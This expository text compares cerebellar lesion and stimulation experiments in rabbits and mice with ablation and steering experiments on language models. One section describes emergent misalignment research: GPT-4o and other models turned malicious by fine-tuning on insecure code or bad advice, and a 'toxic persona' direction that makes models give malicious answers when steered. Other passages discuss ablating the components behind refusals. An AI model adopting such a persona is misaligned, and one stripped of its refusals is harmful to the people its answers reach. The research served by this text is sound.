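### What the reflex and the other eye rule out

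Rabbits with an interpositus lesion on one side still had a normal reflex, which showed that they could close the affected eye. They also learned with the other eye, which showed that they could still hear the tone.

Lesions of the motor nuclei, which do impair performance, have a different effect. In experiments that Thompson and Steinmetz cite, these lesions weakened the reflex, and the learned blink then recovered better than the reflex did. After an interpositus lesion, the reflex is normal and the learned blink does not return. The interpositus lesion that abolished the learned movement of the third eyelid also abolished the learned retraction of the eyeball, the learned closing of the outer lids and the accompanying electrical activity of the muscle that closes them, so the rabbits were not blinking in some way that the experimenters failed to measure.

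Voneida used another control in cats that had learned to bend a foreleg at a signal. Cutting the superior cerebellar peduncle, which carries the interpositus's output, abolished this learned movement, but the cats could still bat a ball. Batting a ball shows that the animal can move the limb voluntarily, while a reflex shows only that the muscles work when something external triggers them.

### Welsh and Harvey's objection

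In 1989 Welsh and Harvey reported that cerebellar lesions impaired the reflex blink as well as the learned one, and concluded that the learned blink was lost because the reflex was damaged.

This could happen even in an animal whose reflex seems to work. Suppose that the eye closes when the motor nuclei receive more than 2 units of excitation, and that in a trained rabbit a strong puff supplies 10 units and the tone supplies 3. A lesion then removes 2 units from each. The rabbit still blinks at the puff, which now delivers 8 units, but never at the tone, which delivers only 1, although the lesion has not damaged the memory. The reflex looks like a good control only because the puff was much stronger than it needed to be.

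Thompson's side answered with experiments by Steinmetz and colleagues (1992) and by Ivkovich, Lockard and Thompson (1993), the latter in *Interpositus Lesion Abolition of the Eyeblink Conditioned Response*. Before surgery, they weakened the puff until the reflex was no larger and no more frequent than the learned blink. In the example, this means turning the puff down from 10 units to 3. A lesion that takes away 2 units should then abolish both responses. In the rabbits, the lesion abolished the learned blink but had no lasting effect on the reflex.

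The experimenters measured both responses in the same animals before and after the lesion, which Thompson and Steinmetz say Welsh and Harvey had not done. Thompson and Steinmetz consider the argument refuted and add that a reanalysis of Welsh and Harvey's own data does not support it. The matched reflex is strong evidence against a general weakness of the blink, although it comes from one side of the dispute. It is weaker evidence against a fault further back in the circuit, because the puff has a route to the motor nuclei that bypasses the cerebellum and the red nucleus. A normal reflex therefore shows only that the part the two responses share is working.

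### What the critics still maintained

Bloedel, Bracha and Larson, in *Real Time Operations of the Cerebellar Cortex* (1993), still attributed the lesion results to impaired performance. They held that the cerebellum coordinates movement as it happens, and that losing its output disturbs brainstem cells that might hold the memory. Their most striking evidence came from rabbits in which Kelly and colleagues had disconnected the forebrain and removed the whole cerebellum. One of these rabbits, given a tone and a puff every 8 to 10 seconds, repeatedly learned the response and lost it when the tone came alone.

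Nordholm, Lavond and Thompson doubted that these were learned blinks. They tested intact rabbits and argued that the criterion was loose enough to count spontaneous blinks as responses to the tone. Bloedel and colleagues replied that their animals made almost no spontaneous blinks and, more persuasively, that the responses shifted when they changed the interval between tone and puff, which chance blinks would not do. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the lesion experiments. If a rabbit can learn without any cerebellum, a rabbit that has lost a cubic millimetre of it should be able to relearn in a year of daily training, but none did. Disconnecting the forebrain may have changed the balance of activity in the brainstem, but that would need a separate test.

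The same group also injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, outside the cerebellum, into part of the trigeminal nucleus and the tissue beside it. The learned blink became smaller and less frequent, but the reflex to the puff stayed the same or grew slightly, and the reflex blink to a light was not reduced. This site therefore passes the selectivity test too, so more than one place on a circuit can pass it. The group proposed that the memory might be stored there. Thompson and Steinmetz answer that cells in this region, like those in the pontine nuclei, lose their neuronal model of the blink when experimenters switch off the red nucleus, so they must receive it from the cerebellum.

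*The cerebellum and eye-blink conditioning* (Bracha, Zbarska and colleagues, 2009) raises a form of the objection that the matched reflex does not answer. Cells in the eyeblink circuit steadily excite or inhibit one another even when no tone sounds, so destroying or silencing one group changes the background activity of the others. If the memory were in cells that need steady excitation from the interpositus, those cells would fail when the interpositus was destroyed or silenced, and the rabbit would seem to have forgotten. The paper calls this the network performance hypothesis. It recommends methods that disturb spontaneous activity less, and interprets their results as evidence that learning changes several regions inside and outside the cerebellum.

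Some evidence connects the interpositus with more than the learned blink. In *Intermediate cerebellum and conditioned eyeblinks*, injecting the interpositus region with muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells, abolished the learned blink and severely impaired the rabbits' ability to hold the eye closed. The second effect looks like a performance deficit, but the rabbits had also learned to hold the eye closed, so the drug may have affected two learned behaviours. The paper proposes a hybrid of the storage and performance hypotheses. In 2018, López-Ramos, Houdek and colleagues still presented these as the two main interpretations in *Timing correlations between cerebellar interpositus neuronal firing and classically conditioned eyelid responses*. One of those colleagues, José Delgado-García, had earlier recorded cells in the interpositus and concluded that it serves only performance. Thompson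 and Steinmetz object that those cells were in the posterior part of the nucleus, whereas the lesions that abolish the learned blink are in the anterior part.

### Double dissociation

A lesion that abolishes behaviour X but spares behaviour Y may show only that X is more easily disrupted. Experimenters try to rule this out with a double dissociation, in which damage at one site abolishes X but spares Y, and damage at a second site does the reverse. If X were simply more easily disrupted than Y, any lesion that abolished Y should also abolish X.

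Mojtahedian and colleagues ran this test in 2007 by training rabbits both to blink and to bend a hind leg at a signal, then injecting muscimol into one of two parts of the anterior interpositus. In the lateral part, the drug abolished the learned blink and had no effect on the learned leg movement. In the medial part, it did the reverse. The two sites are close together in a very small nucleus, so the injections cannot have made the animals generally drowsy, deaf or weak. The result also contradicts Bracha and colleagues' 1999 claim that the interpositus contains no map of the body for learned responses.

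However, the experiment cannot determine where the memory is. The result would be the same if the interpositus stored learned responses arranged by body part, or if it held no memories but sent steady excitation from its lateral part to the eyelid's motor circuit and from its medial part to the leg's. Anatomists already knew that the interpositus has a map of the body, which is compatible with both hypotheses.

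### A reflex for a neural network

The closest match to testing the reflex is prompting the network to produce the same output for another reason. Suppose developers have fine-tuned a language model to refuse dangerous requests, and ablating some component stops the refusals. The model may have needed that component to recognise the danger, to decide to refuse, or just to write "I can't help with that". An experimenter can check the last possibility by asking the ablated model to write a line for a shopkeeper who turns a customer away.

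The control needs matching in strength, for the same reason as in the rabbit. Let *p* be the probability that the model produces the refusal, and measure it as log-odds:

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, adding a fixed amount to the refusal's score always has the same effect, however likely the refusal was at the start. Suppose that the ablation has nothing to do with danger and lowers *L* by 2 in every context. The results would be:

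| Prompt | Refusal before ablation | Refusal after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request | 70% | 24% |
| Firm instruction to write a refusal | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Story prompt, matched in strength | 70% | 24% |

Someone who compared the first two rows would conclude that the ablation removes learned refusal and spares the ability to refuse. The third row shows that it weakens both equally. A simple measure of selectivity is therefore

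*S* = (fall in *L* for the learned behaviour) − (fall in *L* for the control)

with prompts chosen so that both start from about the same value. Here *S* is 2 − 2 = 0.

The choice of control prompt also determines how much of the network the control tests. A model asked to repeat a refusal word for word can copy it from the prompt, much as the reflex blink can bypass the cerebellum. The shopkeeper's line is a better control because the model has to compose a refusal. If the ablation impairs that too, the component may help produce refusals in general, not only the model's own.

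Networks also have a counterpart to the steady background activity that concerned Bracha and colleagues. A component may add roughly the same amount to the running total on every input, and later layers may depend on that amount. Zero ablation removes both this constant amount and whatever varies between inputs, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a behaviour disappears under zero ablation but survives mean ablation, the network probably depended on the component's constant contribution rather than its information about the particular input. The rabbit experimenters could not easily make this comparison, since a lesion removes both.

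### Language units and random units

Many ablation experiments on language models have used weaker controls, such as performance on other tasks or the effect of ablating the same number of randomly chosen units. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used both in *The LLM Language Network*. They adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find the human brain's language areas, which compares activity during sentences with activity during strings of made-up words. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 such strings, all twelve words long. They defined a unit as one number in the model's running total after a given layer, and ranked the units by how reliably each was more active for the sentences than for the strings.

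They then ablated the highest-ranking units in ten models and tested grammar and general language understanding. Removing the top 0.125 per cent, about 160 units in a model with 131,072, caused a large drop in performance (a standardised effect size of 0.8). Removing the same number of random units caused a small drop (0.1). After the top 1 per cent were removed, models that had correctly completed "The quick brown fox" produced strings such as "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

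The comparison with random units shows that the damage depends on which units are zeroed as well as on how many. This result was not guaranteed. When AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units for reasoning or for understanding other people's mental states, ablating them did significantly more harm than ablating random units in only three and four models respectively. But units chosen for strong activity on sentences are likely to be more active than random ones, so zeroing an equal number of them changes the network more. A better comparison would match the random units for layer and typical activity. The units also belong to the running total, so zeroing them raises the problem of passing fibres again.

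Comparison with random units also cannot show that a loss is confined to language. In people, the evidence comes from patients with damage restricted to the language areas, who have severe trouble with language but can largely still do arithmetic and reason. In the models, performance on judgements of grammar and sentiment fell much further than performance on two tests of inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tests may rely on other units. However, if a model was already close to guessing before the ablation, its score could not fall much further, so a small drop does not by itself show that the ability survived. A patient can also point to an answer or write down a number, whereas a language model can answer only through the probabilities it gives to words, which the ablation disturbs directly.

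### Units for a single rule of grammar

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They used half of the pairs to find the 1 per cent of units that best distinguished the two versions. They then zeroed those units and used the other half to test whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

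This measure comes closer to controlling for general damage because both sentences in a pair contain almost the same words. Damage that made all words less predictable would lower both probabilities and could leave the preference unchanged. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. Mean ablation also did more harm than ablating random units, which suggests that the units' background activity does not explain the whole effect.

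Models differed widely around this average, from 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral to 0.76 in DeepSeek. The same units tended to respond to a phenomenon whichever half of the sentences the experimenters used, with overlaps of 63 to 95 per cent averaged over the models. But how consistent the units were did not predict how much harm ablation did. A unit can therefore respond reliably to a rule of grammar without mattering much to the model's use of it. Similarly, the activity of hippocampal cells in Thompson's recordings tracked the blink, although the blink did not depend on those cells.

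Many of these units also respond to more than one rule. For the two kinds of number agreement that differ only in whether the noun or the word before it changes, 86 per cent of the selected units were the same. One unit in Gemma was in the top 1 per cent for 52 of the 67 rules. Ablating the units selected for one rule is therefore likely to impair others. An experimenter could test this by ablating the units for each rule in turn and measuring the loss on all 67, which would give a 67-by-67 table. If a rule has its own units, ablating them would mainly impair that rule, and the largest losses would lie on the table's diagonal. Pairs of such rules would meet the standard that Mojtahedian and colleagues set in the rabbit. Because the agreement rules share units, ablation is more likely to impair blocks of related rules together.

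### Artificial aphasias

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. Some patients speak fluently but make little sense, while others struggle to produce words at all. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, asked whether damage to different parts of a language model also causes different kinds of failure. In five models with about a billion weights each, they damaged one table of weights in one layer at a time by setting 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of its entries to zero. Another language model scored the answers for 21 symptoms adapted from a clinical test. In total, the 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 outputs.

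Damage to attention and damage to the blocks of neurons caused symptoms almost equally often, with at least one symptom in 56.8 per cent of answers after attention damage and 59.4 per cent after damage to the neuron blocks. But attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the sound structure of words, whereas damage to the neuron blocks more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers. This difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so a difference in overall severity cannot explain it. Weakening the puff served roughly the same purpose in the rabbit experiments.

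It falls well short of a double dissociation, though. Neither kind of damage abolished one ability and left another intact, and the overall distance between the two symptom profiles was only 3.73 percentage points, rising to 8.05 when the lesion removed the whole table. Even a clean crossover would not prove that a model has separate modules, because graded damage to a network without them can produce crossed deficits, as Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993. Roll and colleagues cite that work and treat their lesions as stress tests. They do not infer what a part normally does from how the model fails without it. Model size also matters, since damaging a single layer of a model with seven billion weights produced no detectable symptoms.

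Studies comparing damaged language models with patients have made conflicting claims. Roll and colleagues found that some lesions resembled some types of aphasia more than others, but that models and patients differed greatly in the number and combination of their symptoms. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, reported a closer correspondence. They trained a statistical model to predict the site of patients' brain damage from their errors, then gave it the errors of a damaged language model with 13 billion weights. The predicted site matched the real damage in patients with similar errors better than chance in 67 per cent of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3 per cent of the sentence-completion conditions.

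The match is evidence that a damaged network can make errors in humanlike proportions, but it does not link a layer of the network to a region of the brain. The statistical model had learned from patients which errors go with which damage. If it works at all, similar errors should lead it to roughly the right part of the brain, whether they come from a patient, a damaged network or a made-up list. Fridriksson and colleagues also say that the alignment does not imply a shared mechanism.

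### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the lesion method on a machine that engineers already understand completely. For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, running three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing a single transistor made no difference to any game in a little under half of cases, stopped all three in a similar number, and stopped only one or two in the rest.

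The chip has no transistor for Donkey Kong. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and the program that makes one game different from another is in the game's cartridge, outside the processor. A game stops when it needs an operation that the damaged chip can no longer perform, and the other two games still run if they don't need that operation. Yet by the usual standard, a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong is necessary for that game and selective for it. With a second transistor whose loss stops only Space Invaders, it would even form a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call the apparent specificity grossly misleading and doubt that it would hold for other games.

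Testing a wider range of programs, chosen because they might need the same operation for other purposes, would expose the mistake. If Kryvosheieva and colleagues had tested three grammatical phenomena instead of 67, the Gemma unit that responds to 52 of the 67 might have looked specific to one. A control program that produces the same output would not expose the mistake, because it might draw Donkey Kong's opening screen without the missing operation. The transistor would then seem even more specific to the game.

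The same mistake could occur with a component whose ablation stops a model refusing dangerous requests. Suppose the ablated model can still write the shopkeeper's refusal and do arithmetic. The component might hold what fine-tuning taught the model about refusing, or it might recognise danger, an ability the model had before fine-tuning and uses for many purposes. The experimenter can test the second possibility by asking the ablated model to label requests as safe or dangerous, or to explain why a chemical is hazardous. If it fails at these tasks too, the component is not specific to refusal, and fine-tuning may have changed only what the model does once it has recognised danger.

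## Sufficiency: producing the behaviour by activating a part

Lesions and ablations show what a system does without a part. In a stimulation experiment, the researcher instead activates the part and looks for the behaviour. A part is sufficient for a behaviour if, under stated background conditions, the behaviour appears after activating the part, adding it or leaving only that part working.

Researchers use the word "sufficient" for three different findings. Activating a part can replace the signals that normally teach a behaviour, trigger the behaviour directly, or retrieve a stored memory so that the animal or network does what it has learned. These findings need different controls, because activating a part that does not store the memory can still replace the training signals or trigger the behaviour.

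### Training a rabbit without a tone or a puff

If the tone signal enters the cerebellum through the pontine nuclei, electric current in those nuclei should work in place of a tone. When Steinmetz and colleagues tried this in 1986, their rabbits learned to blink at the current faster than rabbits learn to blink at a tone or a light. Cutting the middle cerebellar peduncle abolished the learned blink, so the current was acting through the cerebellum. *Neuronal Activity in the Rabbit Interpositus Nucleus during Classical NM-Conditioning* describes six rabbits that received both kinds of training. As they learned to respond to the current, learning-related activity in the interpositus also increased. According to Thompson and Krupa, some animals trained with pontine current responded fully to a tone straight away, which suggests that the current and the tone activate many of the same neurons.

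In the same year, Mauk and colleagues replaced the puff with electrical current in the inferior olive. Current in one part of the olive makes an untrained rabbit blink, and at other points it makes the animal turn its head or bend a limb. When they paired the current with a tone, the rabbit learned to make that movement in response to the tone.

The movement itself did not teach the rabbits. Olive current too weak to move the animal still worked as a training signal. Current applied just above the olive produced movements, but the rabbits never learned to make them in response to the tone. Chapman and colleagues found something similar in 1988 when they set a current in the interpositus to produce a blink as large as the puff's. Untrained rabbits that received this current after each tone did not learn to blink at the tone, and rabbits that had already learned to do so lost the response.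 But the untrained rabbits later benefited from these sessions when they received the tone with a real puff, so the pairing had probably taught them something they did not yet show. Current in the red nucleus also made rabbits blink, but it gave them no such benefit.

In 1989 Steinmetz and colleagues replaced both the tone and the air puff with electrical stimulation. They delivered a weak current to the pons, followed 250 milliseconds later by a current to the inferior olive, and the rabbits learned the response. The learned response faded when they delivered both currents at the same time. As with a tone and a puff, the first signal had to lead by about 100 milliseconds.

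These experiments are strong evidence that the two input paths are the right ones. They don't show where the memory is, because the two signals could cause the lasting change anywhere they both reach.

### A blink without a memory

Current in the interpositus makes an untrained rabbit blink. Cutting the superior cerebellar peduncle or destroying the red nucleus abolishes this blink, so the signal must travel along the same output path as the learned blink. Thompson and Krupa conclude that the wiring from the interpositus to the eyelid is there from the start.

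The blink is therefore evidence that the stimulated part can drive the eyelid, but not that it stores the memory. Current in the nerve to the eyelid muscles would also close the eye. An experimenter can likewise make almost any language model refuse a request, even one that was never trained to refuse, by raising the scores of the words "I can't" at the last layer.

To show that activation retrieves a memory, the experimenter therefore has to compare a trained animal with an untrained one, or with one that learned something else. If both animals respond the same way, the response does not depend on the learning.

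### Reactivating cells labelled during a shock

Liu, Ramirez and colleagues made this comparison in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012). They used mice in which active cells of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, produced a light-sensitive protein. An antibiotic in the food prevented this labelling, so the experimenters could choose when to label cells by removing the antibiotic.

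They removed it, placed the mice in a box and gave them electric shocks. Later they put the mice in a different box, where the animals had never received a shock, and shone light on the labelled cells. The mice froze, as mice do when afraid.

Two controls showed that freezing depended on which cells the light activated and on what had happened while those cells were active. Mice that went through the same labelling without a shock did not freeze when the light came on, so the cells do not simply drive freezing. Other mice had their cells labelled in a harmless box and then received shocks in another box while the antibiotic prevented further labelling. These mice also had a fear memory, but light on the labelled cells did not make them freeze.

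The result leaves some doubt about where the memory is stored. Learning might have changed the labelled cells, or it might have strengthened their connections to cells elsewhere that produce fear. Either change would make the light cause freezing only in mice that had learned. The experiment therefore shows that the lasting change is in the labelled cells or somewhere their signals go.

### The threshold experiment

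Stimulating two sites can narrow down where the memory is stored. Tracy and colleagues implanted one electrode in a rabbit's pontine nuclei and another in the interpositus, and measured how much current it took at each site to produce a movement before and after training.

Before training, strong pontine current produced various movements, such as a turn of the head. The experimenters then paired a much weaker pontine current with the puff. After training, the current needed to make the rabbit blink was orders of magnitude lower than the current first needed to produce the original movement. When they stopped delivering the puff, the learned blink disappeared and the pontine threshold rose again. The interpositus threshold did not change at any stage. *Evidence of plasticity in the pontocerebellar conditioned stimulus pathway during classical conditioning* (1998) adds that the relation between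 the strength of the interpositus current and the resulting blink also remained stable.

The chain of links that explained the lesion results also explains this one. A signal passes through three links that multiply it by *a*, *b* and *c*. Pontine current enters after the first link, so a current of strength *s* produces an output of *b* × *c* × *s*. Interpositus current enters after the second and produces *c* × *s*. Suppose that the eye closes when the output reaches 1, that *c* is 1, and that training raises *b* from 0.01 to 1. The thresholds are then:

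| Place of the current | Threshold before training | Threshold after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pontine nuclei, 1/(*b* × *c*) | 100 | 1 |
| Interpositus, 1/*c* | 1 | 1 |

If training had changed *c*, both thresholds would have moved. If it had changed only *a*, neither would have. Lesions cannot distinguish these cases.

Thompson and Krupa conclude that learning strengthens connections somewhere between the two electrodes. Two routes through the cerebellum lie between them, a direct one to the interpositus and a longer one through the cerebellar cortex, and the experiment does not distinguish between these routes. The stable interpositus threshold does not rule out a change in the interpositus, because current there can excite the cells or their outgoing axons directly, bypassing the synapses where mossy fibres arrive. If those synapses had grown stronger, only the pontine threshold would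 fall. The pontine threshold could also have fallen because cells near that electrode became easier to excite. And because the rabbits learned to respond to pontine current, the test would miss any change that training with a real tone causes earlier in the tone's pathway.

### What a part can do and what it normally does

Rabbits can learn to blink when electric current is applied to their auditory cortex. The signal travels from there through the pontine nuclei to the cerebellum. But rabbits that had learned to blink at a tone still did so after Mauk and Thompson disconnected the whole cerebral cortex. The auditory cortex can therefore provide a signal for the learned blink, but a rabbit does not need that cortex to make a learned blink at a tone.

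Rats do not learn to blink at a sound until they are between 17 and 24 days old. Thompson and Steinmetz report that 12-day-old rats can learn if the experimenter applies current to the pons instead of playing a sound. So the circuit from the pons onward can learn at an age when rats do not yet learn from sounds.

The spinal cord raises the same problem for claims about storage. Thompson's early work was on animals whose spinal cord had been cut off from the brain. Pairing a weak stimulus with a strong one makes the leg of such an animal bend more strongly to the weak one, and controls show that this depends on the pairing. This does not establish that an intact animal stores a learned leg movement in its spinal cord, because lesions of the cerebellar nuclei or the red nucleus abolish such a movement in intact animals. Thompson and Krupa also cite unpublished work by Steinmetz in which animals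 learned to bend a leg before the experimenters cut the cord. Afterwards the animals showed no sign of the memory, and the earlier training did not help them relearn the movement.

Thompson and Krupa apply this reasoning to the rabbits that seemed to learn after Kelly and colleagues had removed the cerebellum and disconnected the forebrain. Even if those responses were learned, they would show only what the remaining brainstem can learn. To show that the brainstem holds the normal memory, an experimenter would have to train intact animals first, then operate and check whether the response remains.

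Stimulation can mislead in the same way about what teaches the animal. In *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning* (Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues, 2024), mice learned to close an eye when they saw a light. In place of the puff, the experimenters used a laser to activate cells they had made sensitive to it. Activating the climbing fibres from the inferior olive taught the mice to blink at the light, even though the laser itself caused little or no blink. Activating Purkinje cells directly also taught them to blink at the light.

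Purkinje cells produce ordinary spikes almost continuously, and a climbing fibre occasionally triggers a much larger burst called a complex spike. One long-standing hypothesis is that changes in the ordinary spikes can cause learning without input from climbing fibres, and the Purkinje result seems to support it. Silva and colleagues tested this by varying the laser's strength. At moderate strength the laser raised the rate of ordinary spikes, and the mouse blinked when the laser turned off. At high strength it stopped the ordinary spikes, and the mouse blinked when the laser turned on. In both cases the mice learned to blink at the time the laser was due to start. The researchers also activated granule cells, which altered the Purkinje cells' ordinary spikes and caused a blink, but none of the six mice trained that way learned. The best explanation is that direct stimulation of Purkinje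 cells imitates a complex spike.

To find out what normally drives learning, Silva and colleagues went back to a real puff and used light to silence the climbing fibres while it arrived. The mice still blinked at the puff but did not learn. The team also found by accident that mice with a light-sensitive protein in their climbing fibres, which had learned well from the laser, could not learn from a puff even when the laser was off. When the team used a fifth as much of the virus that carries the protein's gene, the mice could learn from a puff again.

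Recordings showed that this was because the larger amount of virus sharply reduced the complex spikes that a puff sets off. It only slightly reduced spontaneous complex spikes, and the paper's description of the reduction as subtle is fair only for those. These experiments used four to six mice per group, and the protein may have affected the cells in other ways. Still, two different ways of weakening the signal had the same effect. Mice therefore need their climbing fibres to learn from a puff, even though stimulating Purkinje cells can also teach them to blink.

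### Steering GPT-4o towards a toxic persona

Steering is the closest match in a network to electrical stimulation. An influential example concerns emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after it was fine-tuned to write insecure code.

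Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the directions in GPT-4o's activity that are responsible for misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity down into a few directions from a stock of 2.1 million. They compared the model's activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked out the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most. Then they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

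The strongest of the ten is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona. When they added it to the original model's activity, the model gave malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. When they subtracted it from the activity of misaligned models, those models' answers improved. Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

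The original GPT-4o had not been fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code, so it corresponds to the untrained rabbit, and it still responded to steering. The experiment therefore has the same limit as stimulating the interpositus with current. It shows that a path from the persona to malicious answers existed before fine-tuning, but not what fine-tuning changed. Wang and colleagues interpret it similarly, proposing that the model learned many characters from its original training text and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes one of the nastier ones more active.

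In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment in four open models. They selected 126 features whose activity fine-tuning had changed and whose descriptions suggested a link with misalignment. About a fifth of these produced misaligned answers when activated in models without the harmful training. Activating one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning that model on bad advice had made at most 35 per cent misaligned. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective feature reached only 16 per cent, less than fine-tuning did.

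The effect depends on which features are steered. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. At their best steering strength, these random features produced misaligned answers 0.06 to 0.20 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the selected features.

However, how strongly a feature can produce misalignment does not reliably indicate its role in the fine-tuned model. The features that fine-tuning had changed most were not the ones that worked best for steering. Subtracting the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably improve the misaligned models, but adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misaligned answers in one Gemma 2 model from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent. Several different interventions can therefore suppress the behaviour,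 so success with one does not identify the cause. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it give more false information, and that no single direction reproduced the whole pattern of behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding bad answers instead of showing it examples, and it too became misaligned. Because a reward is only one number, they suggest that the training draws on something the model already contains. Vetter and colleagues trained models on raw web pages that strongly activate the misalignment features, which raised the activity of the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases. They also turned pages for three of the features into answers to questions, keeping the human wording and meaning as far as possible. Models trained on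 these answers never gave more than 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, and those with the highest rates were also highly incoherent. Training on answers that another model wrote on the same themes raised the rate to as much as 10.8 per cent. Making a persona more active in training is apparently not enough by itself, although the rise in activity may also have been too small.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the role of assistant. That would resemble the rabbit, in which the path from the interpositus to the eyelid exists from birth and training connects the tone to it. An experiment like Tracy's could test this idea. The experimenter would steer the model at an early layer and at a later one, before and after fine-tuning, and find the steering strength at each layer that makes, say, 20 per cent of answers misaligned. If fine-tuning lowers this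 threshold only at the early layer, it changed something between the two layers.

A trained rabbit does not blink until a signal arrives, but a misaligned model gives some bad answers without any steering. The experimenter should therefore use questions that both versions of the model answer well. Fine-tuning also usually changes every layer, so both thresholds may move. In that case, copying the changed weights of some layers into the original model would be a more direct test.

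### Neurons for Barack Obama

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) made the stronger claim that activating a single neuron can let a language model retrieve what it has learned about a person or place. For each of 200 well-known names, they looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

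To test whether the model needs the neuron, they first multiplied its activity by a negative number. At −3, the Obama neuron's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump barely changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this test. The test reverses the neuron's signal instead of removing it, so a model might still recall the facts if the neuron were silent.

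To test sufficiency, they replaced the name in each question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the model's activity at the X to an average over many names, then activated the neuron for the missing name, such as the Obama neuron. They counted a success if the first piece of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely continuations. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name, activating the right neuron succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time. Using the average alone succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time, as did activating the neuron for a different name.

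Activating the wrong neuron serves as a control, like the mice whose cells Liu and colleagues labelled in a harmless box. It shows that the answer depends on which neuron the experimenter activates. An untrained network would also fail the test, because it has not learned who anyone's spouse is. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona worked in the model before fine-tuning, but Qwen can produce these facts only because it learned them in training. The Qwen experiment is therefore closer to retrieving a memory. But it resembles applying current to the pons of a trained rabbit, which causes a learned blink even though the change made by training may lie further along the path. Yona and colleagues accept this, and describe the neurons as access points to facts that may be spread over other parts of the model.

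The neurons also may not do this alone in normal use. The averaged activity already represents X as a name of some kind, so the neuron only has to indicate which one. The experimenters also chose the strength that worked best for each name, up to 200 times the neuron's usual distance from its average, and they say this may make the results look better than they are. Some neurons may respond to a word instead of a person or place. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and the method reads activity at the end of the name, where both names in each pair have the same word. But most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and the names for Paris in several languages also shared a neuron.

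The results also varied across the seven models Yona and colleagues tested. In the six besides the main model, they found similar candidate neurons in early layers, but weaker evidence that these neurons control what the model recalls. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of the main model, had nearly the same neurons for the same names. Outside the Qwen family the effects were much less consistent, so single neurons of this kind may be peculiar to some models.

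### "Necessary and sufficient"

Biologists often call a group of cells necessary and sufficient for a behaviour when removing it abolishes the behaviour and activating it produces the behaviour. Yoshihara and Yoshihara object in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary* (2018) that this misuses a term from logic. In logic, A is necessary and sufficient for B only if A and B always occur together. The two experiments do not show that, partly because removal tests what the cells' natural activity contributes, whereas stimulation imposes activity that may never occur naturally.

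The interpositus is necessary for the learned blink but not for the reflex blink, which survives without it. Current in the interpositus is sufficient to make even an untrained rabbit blink, but that blink is not learned. It is therefore wrong to call the interpositus "necessary and sufficient for the blink", because the two conditions apply to different behaviours. Taken literally, "sufficient" would also mean that no other part is needed, but the current has no effect without the red nucleus.

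Gomez-Marin makes a different objection in *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior* (2017), that finding a circuit that passes both tests does not explain the behaviour. Someone who knows that the toxic persona makes GPT-4o malicious still does not know why training on insecure code activates that persona.

The best reply to the logical objection is that scientists seldom mean the words in the strict sense. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the standard account of the looser sense in 1965. When investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they know that short circuits do not always start fires and that fires have other causes. They mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions, including oxygen and something to burn, that together were enough. Likewise, current in the interpositus is sufficient for a blink given an intact path to the eyelid.

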